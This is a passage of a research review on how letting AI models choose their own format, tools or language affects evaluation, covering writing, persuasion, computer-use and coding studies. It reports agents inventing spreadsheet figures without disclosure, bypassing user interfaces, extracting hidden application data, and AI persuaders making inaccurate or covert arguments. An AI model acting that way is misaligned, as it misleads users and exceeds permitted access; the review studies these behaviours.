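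All six models, each with about seven billion parameters, did worse as the number of constraints increased. Between 7 and 39 constraints, the share satisfied fell by about 35% for LLaMA-2 and 20% for Gemma. LLaMA-2's stories were about as coherent with 23 constraints as with 7, but the share of constraints they satisfied fell by 25%. A grader who looked only at coherence would have missed this decline, because LLaMA-2 kept its stories coherent partly by ignoring the instructions.

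These declines may not measure creativity. A 500-word story with 39 constraints must satisfy a new one about every 13 words, so a model may fail because it loses track of them. Skilled human writers might also produce worse stories under so many arbitrary constraints, but the test includes none for comparison. The results are still good evidence that these models' scores on a loose request did not predict their scores on a specific one.

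### Comparisons with human writers

Studies in which readers compare AI with human writing also differ in how much the models can choose. *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026) assigned six models a form, the haiku, and a season, and mixed their poems with human haiku about the same seasons. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, went further by also assigning the writing style and the events.

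| Study | Genre | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marco and colleagues | Film synopsis | About 600 words | A title from either contender |
| Thennal and Hatzel | Short story | Word limit | A Reddit user's prompt |
| *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* | Haiku | Set by the form | An assigned season |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Imitation of a named author | Up to 450 words | Detailed notes on the content |

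Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. The writers and three models each received 20 passages by a well-known author, a description of the author's style and notes on what should happen in the new passage. Readers then compared a human and an AI version without knowing which was which. In a second condition, the researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the 50 authors. Converted from the reported odds ratios, these are the shares of comparisons in which readers chose the AI text:

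| | Trained writers: quality | Trained writers: style | General readers: quality | General readers: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with instructions only | 27% | 29% | 57% | 51% |
| AI also trained on the author | 58% | 74% | 70% | 80% |

Models given only instructions kept their usual habits. An automatic detector flagged 97% of their texts but only 3% of those from the retrained models. The trained writers disliked the texts that were most recognisable to the detector, partly because of clichés. Testers therefore cannot assume that a model has adopted the style assigned in the prompt.

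The two groups of readers also had different standards. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that general readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, whereas the trained writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and characters' inner lives. General readers agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would by chance.

The notes supplied the events, so the AI could not win by choosing an easy subject. But they also removed much of the invention from the task, since they described a passage that a celebrated author had already written. The format may also have disadvantaged the human writers, who had to imitate someone else after training that encourages writers to develop their own voice. The results therefore do not show who would write the better story if free to choose the subject, or whether the AI could sustain its quality over a whole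 novel.

Poetry studies often ask readers to identify the author as well. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), readers who knew nothing about the authors rated AI poems at 5.30 out of 7 and human poems at 4.18. They thought humans had written 61% of the AI poems and 55% of the human poems. The comparison used only ten poems, so the choice of poems could account for much of the difference in ratings. Ratings were also 0.81 points higher when readers were told that named poets, rather than an AI, had written the poems. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect of such labels on ratings of short fiction.

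Readers who cannot identify AI poems may still notice a lack of variety if they read enough of them. *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026) reports that 16 readers identified the source correctly only 45% of the time, and concludes that AI has reached stylistic balance with human poets. But the readers judged poems one at a time, which cannot reveal repetition. In *Pron vs Prompt*, the experts became better at recognising GPT-4's work as they read more of its synopses.

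## Persuasion experiments

In a persuasion experiment, researchers measure whether a text or conversation changed someone's mind. An AI system told to persuade can choose how much to write, how fast to reply and how many claims to make. Its human competitors can make the same choices, but none of them can type 300 words in a second. If the AI wins, the reason may be that its arguments were better or just that it made more of them. In 2026 researchers tested this by limiting AI systems to the message length and reply speed of humans.

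### How a persuasion experiment works

The standard design has four steps:

1. A participant rates a statement, such as a proposed government policy, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement).
2. A computer assigns the participant at random to a persuader or to a control group.
3. The participant converses with the persuader, usually by typing. The control group discusses something unrelated or has no conversation.
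4. The participant rates the statement again.

The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, usually adjusted for each participant's starting rating. The control group matters because ratings can change without persuasion. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied people who believed a conspiracy theory. Belief fell by 14.6 points on average after an AI argued against the theory, but it also fell by 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated topic. The arguments therefore account for about 13 points.

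Random assignment in this design gives good evidence that the conversation changed people's ratings. It gives much weaker evidence about which feature of the conversation changed them, because the persuader chooses many features at once. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers decided which side each model argued and gave it one of eight instructions, such as telling stories or supplying facts and evidence. Each model still determined how many claims it made and whether they were true.

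Two of these experiments also included people who only read a 200-word message by the AI. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and its conversations moved it by 2.9 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and its conversations by 3.6 points more. The back-and-forth may explain the difference, but a conversation of several turns also lets a model write more than 200 words.

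### AI against trained persuaders

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used the same basic design to compare AI with people. Its four experiments included 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant discussed one of ten UK policies with either a person or a model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, without being told which. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers told every model to rely on information, which had been the most effective instruction in the 2025 experiments.

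The researchers also tried to give the people a good chance. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policies, and the researchers paid them to study the issues. The best performers in every group except the random one could win up to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
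|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from a statistical model that estimates the AI's effect separately in each experiment. In that model, the AI's lead over the debaters before coaching is 6.0 points instead of 4.6. The highest estimate for any individual in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

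For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI. It also showed them how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the participant's rating, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims that could be fact-checked. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

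The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children asked participants to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence.

Most of the change in opinion later faded. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The small remaining effect makes it less likely that participants had only been saying what the researchers wanted to hear.

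### Holding the AI to human length and speed

In all these comparisons, the AI could write messages of any length, while the people were limited by how fast they could think and type. The second experiment therefore included a constrained AI, whose messages had to match those of the elite debaters in average length and delay.

| | Words per message | Delay before reply | Effect compared with free AI (points) |
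|---|---|---|---|
| Free AI | 294 | Under 1 second | |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | −6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 |

The constraint removed the free AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters. The difference between the constrained AI and the debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6, which rules out a lead as large as the free AI's but not a small difference in either direction.

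The 4.2-point difference between the two versions of the AI (interval 2.8 to 5.5) is a choice gap. It applies if the target use requires messages of human length at human speed. It is unusually well measured because the researchers ran both conditions in the same experiment and randomly assigned participants to them.

The constraint reduced the AI's effect only to about 9.7 points, which matched the best human group and was roughly twice the effect of random members of the public. The constrained AI may also have been slightly more persuasive than the debaters were before coaching. The unconstrained AI led those debaters by 6.0 points and led the constrained AI by 4.2, which puts the constrained AI 1.8 points ahead of the debaters. This is only a rough estimate because it combines results from two experiments.

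### How the researchers matched the length

The delay was easy to impose, because software can hold back a finished message. Length was harder. When the researchers asked for messages of a certain length, some models regularly wrote more and others less. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave each model a new target every day:

daily target = (E − pM)/(1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. The formula gives the average length that the model's remaining messages must have for its final average to equal E.

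Suppose that E is 51 words and that a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. The next target is

(51 − 0.4 × 60)/(1 − 0.4) = 27/0.6 = 45 words

If the model averages 45 words from then on, its final average will be 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 45 = 51. If it overshoots again, the target falls further. For example, if it averages 54 words over the next 20% of conversations, its average so far will be 58 and its next target will be 40.5.

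This worked well for the average, which ended at 55 words, but it doesn't match the lengths of individual messages. A model could write 60 words per message early in the experiment and 42 later, while the debaters wrote about 51 throughout. If most of a message's persuasive effect comes from its first few dozen words, those two patterns could have different effects despite their equal averages.

The limit also applied to each message rather than to the whole conversation. A conversation could last up to ten turns, and the participant could end it after the second, so the constrained AI and the debaters could still differ in how much they wrote in total.

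### The number of claims

The constraint also reduced the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation by 68%, from about 37 to about 12, while messages became 81% shorter. Unless the constrained AI sent many more messages, it must have made more claims per word, apparently to make up for some of the lost length.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the number of claims it can make, and participants' ratings of their conversation partners support this. The constraint lowered ratings of argument strength and of how much participants had learned by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 to 7 points, and the AI seemed more human to them.

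The researchers also compared 13 sets of conversations, some with people and some with AI. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between these sets (R² = 0.89). They measured claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation.

This is weaker evidence than the result of the constraint itself, because the researchers controlled length and delay but the persuaders chose how many claims to make. Thirteen averages can correlate for other reasons. For instance, people who know more facts may also explain them better.

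The comparison between the coached debaters and the constrained AI fits the theory poorly. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about three claims to between four and five. If the debaters' claims were counted the same way as the AI's, the constrained AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims across all conversations, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI, with an interval from −0.1 to 3.0. An additional claim from a debater may therefore have been more persuasive than one from the AI.

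The 2025 experiments provide stronger evidence that information persuades, because the researchers assigned the models' strategies at random. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some psychological techniques did worse than this basic instruction, including one that adapts arguments to the listener's moral values. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. By that estimate, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the constrained AI's effect by about 7.5 points, but the effect fell by only 4.2. Most likely, each further claim adds less than the one before, though the studies also used different models and issues.

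### Persuasion with false claims

Unlike tests of factual writing, a persuasion score does not penalise false claims. In the 2025 experiments, instructing one version of GPT-4o to supply facts raised the number of claims it made per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25, but the share that was accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Inaccurate claims in a typical conversation therefore rose from about 2 to 9 or 10, and accurate claims from about 8 to 15 or more.

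The inaccurate claims may be a by-product of saying more and may not themselves make the model more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a version of Llama to use made-up information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but the model did not become more persuasive. That increase is too small to show how persuasive a model would be if most of its claims were false.

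Participants in the 2026 experiments were poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only weakly (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

This matters for a health department that wants to use an AI to encourage vaccination and has to check everything the AI says. The results of a free-format test would include the effect of claims that the department would have to remove. To predict how persuasive the AI would be in actual use, the department would need a test in which the AI could use only approved facts.

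### Length or speed?

The constrained AI wrote shorter messages and sent them more slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute its reduced persuasiveness to lower throughput, the amount of text a persuader produces in a given time. But their experiment cannot separate the effects of length and speed, because it tested only long, fast messages and short, slow ones. Separating them would require also testing 55-word messages that arrive at once and 294-word messages that arrive after a minute and a half.

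Either change could matter. Shorter messages contain fewer claims, and slower ones may bore participants or give them time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the free AI's long, rapid messages may have given people less opportunity to evaluate its claims and argue against them.

Costello and colleagues tested shorter messages without adding a delay. In their first experiment, 1,290 people who believed a conspiracy theory talked with a GPT-4 model that argued against it. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. These are some of the results:

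| Change to the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| AI told to be as short as possible while still persuasive | 13.8 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| AI told not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Asking the AI for short replies cut its text from 1,226 words per conversation to 588 and its claims from 26 to 18. Belief fell slightly more than with the longer replies, though the difference could be due to chance. Removing evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect.

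This experiment does not establish that the delay, rather than message length, hurt the constrained AI. The model sent three messages per conversation, so its "short" messages still averaged 196 words, more than three times as many as the constrained AI's. An AI might lose little when its messages shrink from 400 words to 200 but much more when they shrink to 55. The experiment could also reliably detect only differences of about 6 to 7 points, so it could easily have missed a loss as large as the constrained AI's. Conspiracy theories may also respond to evidence differently from opinions about policy.

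*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) varied the maximum length of arguments that language models wrote to persuade other models. Longer arguments were generally more persuasive, especially on questions with objective answers, but the gains eventually stopped. This suggests that the effect of adding length depends on how long the argument already is, though models may not respond to long messages as people do.

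In a second experiment, Costello and colleagues replaced the conversation with a single message written for each participant. The message kept an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%. A large effect therefore does not require fast replies to objections, at least when the AI already knows why someone holds a belief.

### The limits on the human persuaders

The experimenters also restricted the human participants. They disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could submit AI-generated text, and they prevented human persuaders from typing while waiting for a reply. The persuaders had to write every message from scratch during the conversation, whereas a real campaigner who often answers the same question would probably paste in a prepared reply with several facts. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may have slowed the human persuaders.

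Text also suits AI better than it suits people whose skills are in speaking. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute in the experiment, whereas people commonly speak at well over 100. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but in the experiment they could not use their voice, face or manner. It is uncertain how much less persuasive this made them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political videos persuaded only slightly more than text, but that research tested recorded videos rather than doorstep conversations.

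A more formal contest produced a closer result. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 debates between Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced debaters. Each debate had six turns and five judges, who did not know who the debaters were. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 contestants. It generally scored higher than the people on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but about the same on most measures of substance, including evidence and originality. The even result does not show that the fixed number of turns held the model back, because this model is older than those in the 2026 persuasion experiments and the judges were choosing a winner.

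The free and constrained conditions are useful for different questions. If a political party wants to know whether an AI would persuade more voters by text chat than its volunteers, the free condition is the relevant one, since nobody would make the party slow the AI down. For that party, the AI's lead of 4 to 8 points is real even if it comes entirely from volume. The party would also need to consider that its volunteers can paste prepared text, which would probably reduce the lead.

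The constrained condition better predicts how an AI would do in exchanges with short messages and human response times, such as a debate by text message. It is also a fairer test of whether AI chooses better arguments than an expert who writes the same amount. On that test, AI and the coached debaters were about equal. Neither condition predicts how an AI would do in a spoken debate, where both sides get the same number of minutes and the audience cannot reread anything.

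### Persuasion in ordinary use

In all these experiments, the researchers also decide whether a persuasive conversation takes place, which an AI cannot normally choose. They pick the issue and pay people to discuss it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) examined what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

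They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of getting used to it, the participants were randomly divided into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. It could add one or two sentences on the subject, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted naturally.
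- Another group used the ordinary chatbot.
- The last group also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

Velez and colleagues then treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the vote by 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points (interval 16.9 to 24.9). On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations.

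Part of the explanation is that the chatbot rarely made its covert arguments. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the conversations, and never to 40% of its users. The researchers had tried to create more openings by adding economic news and suggested topics, and had chosen the issue because it is relevant to everyday subjects such as jobs and money.

The covert chatbot's arguments reached fewer people, but this explains only part of the difference. Being assigned the covert chatbot raised the share of people who encountered at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by this increase gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations among the people the arguments reached, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats had suggested more openings for these arguments received more than twice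 as many of them, but their opinions did not change more.

Length is one possible reason, since the sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. But the covert arguments were also less direct, and participants often encountered them long before the final survey, whereas those in the open conversation answered the questions immediately afterwards. The experiment cannot show how much each of these differences contributed.

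An earlier test on the same platform lies between the two. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions to present social media favourably to some of them. This moved their views by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert arguments about basic income. The comparison is rough because the issue and the questions were different, but it suggests that a chatbot can persuade people covertly if someone else ensures that the subject comes up.

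A company could instruct its chatbot to raise politics more often or argue at greater length, but users might object. Even the restrained version made participants slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. The study covered one issue, and its participants knew they might encounter persuasive messages. The effect of a real campaign would also depend on how many people had an open conversation with the chatbot. If 2% of voters did, and they moved by 21 points on average, the overall vote would move by about 0.4 points.

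## Agents that choose their own tools

An agent's choice of tools can be hard to see, because many tests of computer use score only the final state of the machine. For example, an agent can pass a test of spreadsheet skills without ever opening the spreadsheet program, as long as the final file is correct.

### Clicking and scripting

People mostly operate a computer through its graphical interface: the windows, menus and buttons on the screen. An agent can do the same in a loop:

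1. The test setup starts a virtual machine, which is a complete computer simulated in software, and gives the agent an instruction.
2. The agent receives a screenshot and returns an action, such as a click at certain coordinates, some typed text or a keyboard shortcut.
3. The test setup carries out the action and sends a new screenshot.
4. This continues until the agent declares the task finished or runs out of steps.
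5. A checking program compares the files and settings on the machine with the required result.

The agent can also work from the command line by typing text commands in a terminal. One command can run a script, a short program that carries out many steps. For example, the agent may be told to fill every blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. It can click through the sheet to find the blank cells, copy the right value into each and save the file. It can also open the file in Python, fill the cells with a few lines of code and save it without looking at the sheet. Either method passes because the resulting files contain the same values.

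The two routes need different abilities. Clicking requires an agent to recognise controls in a picture, aim accurately and notice when a dialog box has appeared. Scripting requires it to know file formats and write working code. If the agent may use either route, a pass shows only that one of them worked.

### What an OSWorld score shows

XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released OSWorld, a widely used test of computer use, in 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation, later examined each of its 361 tasks. Most are small, such as colouring the background of an image, and the median task needs six actions. Epoch AI judged that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the intended clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts.

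Some of this is part of the test, since one task explicitly calls for a way to close a frozen program from the command line. In other cases the agent takes a route the designers did not intend, and the scoring does not penalise it. On the official leaderboard at the time, models with tools for running code scored considerably higher than agents that had only the graphical interface. Removing those tools did not always prevent scripting. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4, which had no code tool in its setup, install Python packages to build a table of contacts.

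By these estimates, an agent could score about 45% with little skill at using a graphical interface. A much higher score is more informative. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduces a harder successor to the test, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version of the original. Even if the model passed every task in Epoch AI's two groups, it must also have passed about 70% of the remaining tasks (38.5 of 55 percentage points). This minimum is approximate, because XLANG Lab keeps revising the tasks and about 10% of them have serious errors.

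*Towards Universal Digital Agents* (May 2026) ran two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, on OSWorld-Verified without adding any special method for controlling the screen. The results suggest that scripts can do even more of the test.

| Model | Graphical agent | Coding agent | Coding agent, audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 54.0% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 49.9% | 68.5% |

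The graphical agents still did better, but by official scoring the coding agents passed about half of a test designed for graphical work. The size of the gap depends heavily on whether one uses the official or the audited scores. If an agent can pass 54% of the tasks without much clicking, the minimum share of the remaining tasks that Opus 4.8 must have passed falls from 70% to 64%.

A high score on OSWorld is therefore good evidence that an agent can complete simple desktop tasks correctly by some method. Someone who only wants a corrected spreadsheet needs to know little more. But a hotel whose old booking system can only be operated through its graphical interface would need separate results for the tasks that require clicking.

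### Longer tasks and different habits

OSWorld 2.0 contains 108 tasks, such as preparing an expense claim from emails, bank records and receipts. They take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original OSWorld tasks. Agents complete a task only if they pass all of its checks, but they earn partial credit for passing some. In the results published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, completing 20.6% of tasks and earning 54.8% partial credit. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures probably understate what the best agents can now do.

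The same models used very different mixes of tools. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, direct file edits and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these methods and about 37% on the graphical interface. The two models earned almost equal partial credit, at 49.5% for GPT-5.5 and 48.9% for Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. The models differ in many other ways, and *OSWorld 2.0* based its analysis of tool use on one run per model, so these results don't show that using the graphical interface helps an agent finish tasks.

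Two tasks show how a script can go wrong. In one, the agent had to add approved purchases to a workbook while new messages changed the rules. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying code directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 left the contents intact but missed one of the approvals. The other task required an animated transition made with a presentation program's own Morph feature, and GPT-5.5 produced a series of finished pictures instead. The checks caught this because they covered how the presentation was built. A check of the pictures alone might have accepted it.

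In about a third of 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agent bypassed the interface a user would see, and in about 14% it extracted hidden information from an application. *OSWorld 2.0* treats both behaviors as safety problems because an agent that forces its way past an obstacle can damage a user's work or expose private data.

Agents that choose their own tools also complicate the measurement. In one task, a pop-up moves around a travel site, so an agent working from screenshots clicks where the pop-up used to be. An agent that sent its booking straight to the site's server would never have to close the pop-up, so its success wouldn't show that it could. The researchers therefore read runs by three models and recorded whether each agent had handled a particular difficulty, failed because of it, or never faced it, sometimes because it took a shortcut. These records let a tester distinguish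 agents that handled a difficulty from those that avoided it, but someone has to examine every run.

Differences between test setups add to the problem. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes software that gives an agent both graphical actions and direct access to the command line on OSWorld 2.0, whereas the main official tests typically provide only graphical actions. If an agent scores higher with this software, part of the gain may come from direct command-line access. But agents in the official tests can still use the command line by opening a terminal window and typing into it. Terminal commands made up about a quarter of the actions that *OSWorld 2.0* analysed.

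### Holding agents to one kind of action

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, closed off these detours. (The initials stand for graphical user interface and command-line interface.) They prepared 440 tasks in 18 applications, including an audio editor, a drawing program and a web browser. Every agent got the same instruction, starting files and final checks, but could use only one kind of action:

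- Graphical agents worked from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. They could not open a terminal, even by clicking on it.
- Command-line agents used "skills", which are ready-made commands for a particular application, such as one that adds a labelled shape to a diagram. They could look at files with other tools but could not use their own scripts to change them.

The researchers rewrote the instructions to describe only the desired result and removed tasks that depended on one interface. The agents' prompts stated the restrictions, so the comparison is valid only if the agents obeyed them.

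| Model | Graphical | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 48.2% |

The best graphical agent passed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best command-line agent passed 48.2%. This gap understates the effect of the assigned tools, because the command-line agent used a newer model. The three models tested with both sets of tools scored 24 to 35 points lower on the command line.

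The better tool also depended on the application. GPT-5.4 passed 88% of web tasks by clicking and none with commands, but in 3D design it passed 61% with commands and 47% by clicking. All the command-line agents built a four-page diagram of a software system, while every graphical agent failed. In the runs that Zhou and colleagues describe, the graphical agents ran out of steps with most of the pages unfinished. When the task was to add four chapter labels to an audiobook, all the graphical agents passed and all the command-line agents failed.

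These results allow a rough calculation of the choice gap, because the published percentages imply how many tasks each of the 12 categories contains. If GPT-5.4 had always used the better kind of action for each category, it would have passed 60.9% of the tasks, only 1.8 points more than by clicking alone. But if the target use required clicking for a random half of the tasks and these commands for the other half, the model would pass about 41.7%, and the choice gap would be about 19 points. A real agent could gain more by choosing well on each task, or less by choosing badly.

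It is tempting to conclude that the models are weak at command-line work, but most of the weakness was in the skills. Zhou and colleagues found that the original commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks. For example, one agent had to rename four objects in a 3D design, but the command it tried could not read the program's own file format. The researchers had Codex with GPT-5.5 repair the commands until they could satisfy every check, and then ran the tasks again:

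| GPT-5.5 on the command line | Original skills | Repaired skills |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 48.2% | 69.3% |
| Note-taking and reference software | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| Communication | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Spreadsheets | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Web | 35.3% | 35.3% |

With repaired skills, the command-line agent scored 10 points higher than the best graphical agent. Zhou and colleagues call this an upper bound, because the repairs used information from the checks that later graded the agent. The improvement is still strong evidence that the original 48.2% score reflected gaps in the tools as well as the model's ability. Even after the repairs, the agent did poorly on spreadsheet and web tasks.

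The checks could also favour one route. In another 3D design task, the agent had to add a sphere and label it "Planet". The design program gives a new sphere the internal name "Sphere", and the check required that name. A command-line agent used "Planet" for both the label and the internal name and failed, although a user might never have noticed the difference.

The graphical agents had different problems. In a sample of 80 failed runs by GPT-5.4, 61% failed because the agent carried out the steps incorrectly or incompletely, and 39% because it didn't find the right control. The researchers then added explicit directions, including menu paths and the order of actions, to 176 tasks. GPT-5.4 worked 21% faster, but its pass rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, so knowing the procedure was evidently not enough to carry it out reliably on a screen.

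All these results come from restricted agents. An agent that is allowed to write any script, as in *Towards Universal Digital Agents*, does not depend on ready-made commands in the same way. The 48.2% result therefore cannot be used to predict how well an unrestricted coding agent would do on the same tasks.

### How agents and people do the same work

An agent may use scripts even when a task is easier to do visually. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared 48 professionals with four agent setups on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The setups were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source agent OpenHands with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. All four could click and type in a graphical interface as well as run programs.

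The agents used programs in 93.8% of their work, even to make slides and design a logo. People used a wider range of tools, such as Excel and PowerPoint. The agents took 88.3% less time on tasks that both they and the people completed successfully, but their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the people's.

One task, which was easy for people, required the agent to enter the amounts from photographed bills into a spreadsheet. The agent could not extract the figures, so it invented plausible ones and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning this. In another task, an agent struggled to read the company reports the user had supplied and searched the web for other copies. Those reports were public, so the substitution may have done little harm, but with a company's private accounts it could have led to a report based on the wrong data.

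These are clear cases of avoidance, yet the invented figures would pass a test that checked only whether a spreadsheet existed and had the right columns. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may encourage such behaviour when it rewards an agent for producing an output but doesn't check the output's quality.

An agent can also choose a worse method than one it could follow if told to. When the researchers gave the agent a description of how a person had done the bills task, it viewed the bills one at a time, collected the amounts and completed the spreadsheet correctly. The choice gap on this task was negative because the agent did worse when it chose the method. A similar description did not help on a data analysis task, where the agent got stuck finding the right files. Two examples are too few to tell how often an assigned method would help.

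These agents date from 2025, and newer ones don't necessarily script nearly everything. Opus 4.7, for example, divided its effort evenly on OSWorld 2.0. GPT-5.4 passed well over half of the tasks in *GUI vs. CLI* by clicking alone, so it is no longer safe to assume that agents have the poor visual skills Wang and colleagues saw. It is less clear whether agents have stopped inventing data, because neither newer test measured how often they do it.

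### Choosing a programming language

An agent that decides to write a program must also choose a language. The older models that Twist and colleagues tested usually chose Python, even for projects it did not suit. On ordinary programming problems that named no language, each model wrote 90% to 97% of its solutions in Python.

To find out whether this habit hides a weakness, a tester has to assign other languages. Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LCB*, did so with problems from programming contests. They gave 24 models the same problems in each of 12 languages and counted a program as correct only if it passed every hidden test. These are some of the results, averaged over ten runs:

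| Model | Python | C++ | Rust | Scala | Average of 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1% | 72.3% | 70.5% | 54.1% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0% | 75.8% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3% | 68.0% | 63.1% | 62.3% | 63.1% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4% | 44.2% | 2.8% | 6.0% | 22.7% |

For a model that always writes Python when free to choose, the choice gap is its Python score minus its average score in the languages the target use requires. If a company needs all 12 languages equally often, the gap is about 3 points for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek, 10 for Qwen3 and 42 for OpenReasoning-Nemotron. OpenReasoning-Nemotron trails DeepSeek by only 2 points in Python but by 60 in Rust. A test that let the models choose the language could easily miss this difference.

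Ivanova and colleagues attribute the steepest declines to the models' lack of training in several languages. Some failures may instead be input or output errors. Each program had to read its input and print its answer in an exact form, and a model that knew the solution might still get this wrong in an unfamiliar language. The study used contest problems, which are a narrow sample of programming, and included no closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

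The two sets of results are hard to combine because Twist and colleagues mostly tested other models, but both studies included the Qwen2.5-Coder family. In the free-format test, a Qwen2.5-Coder model used Python on 95% of the problems. In assigned languages, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 27.5% in Python, 30.5% in Java, 26.9% in C++ and 24.7% in Rust, so its preference for Python hid little weakness in Java, C++ or Rust. It scored only 6.3% in JavaScript, but a smaller version scored 22.6%, so the low score may reflect a fault in how the larger model formatted its answers.

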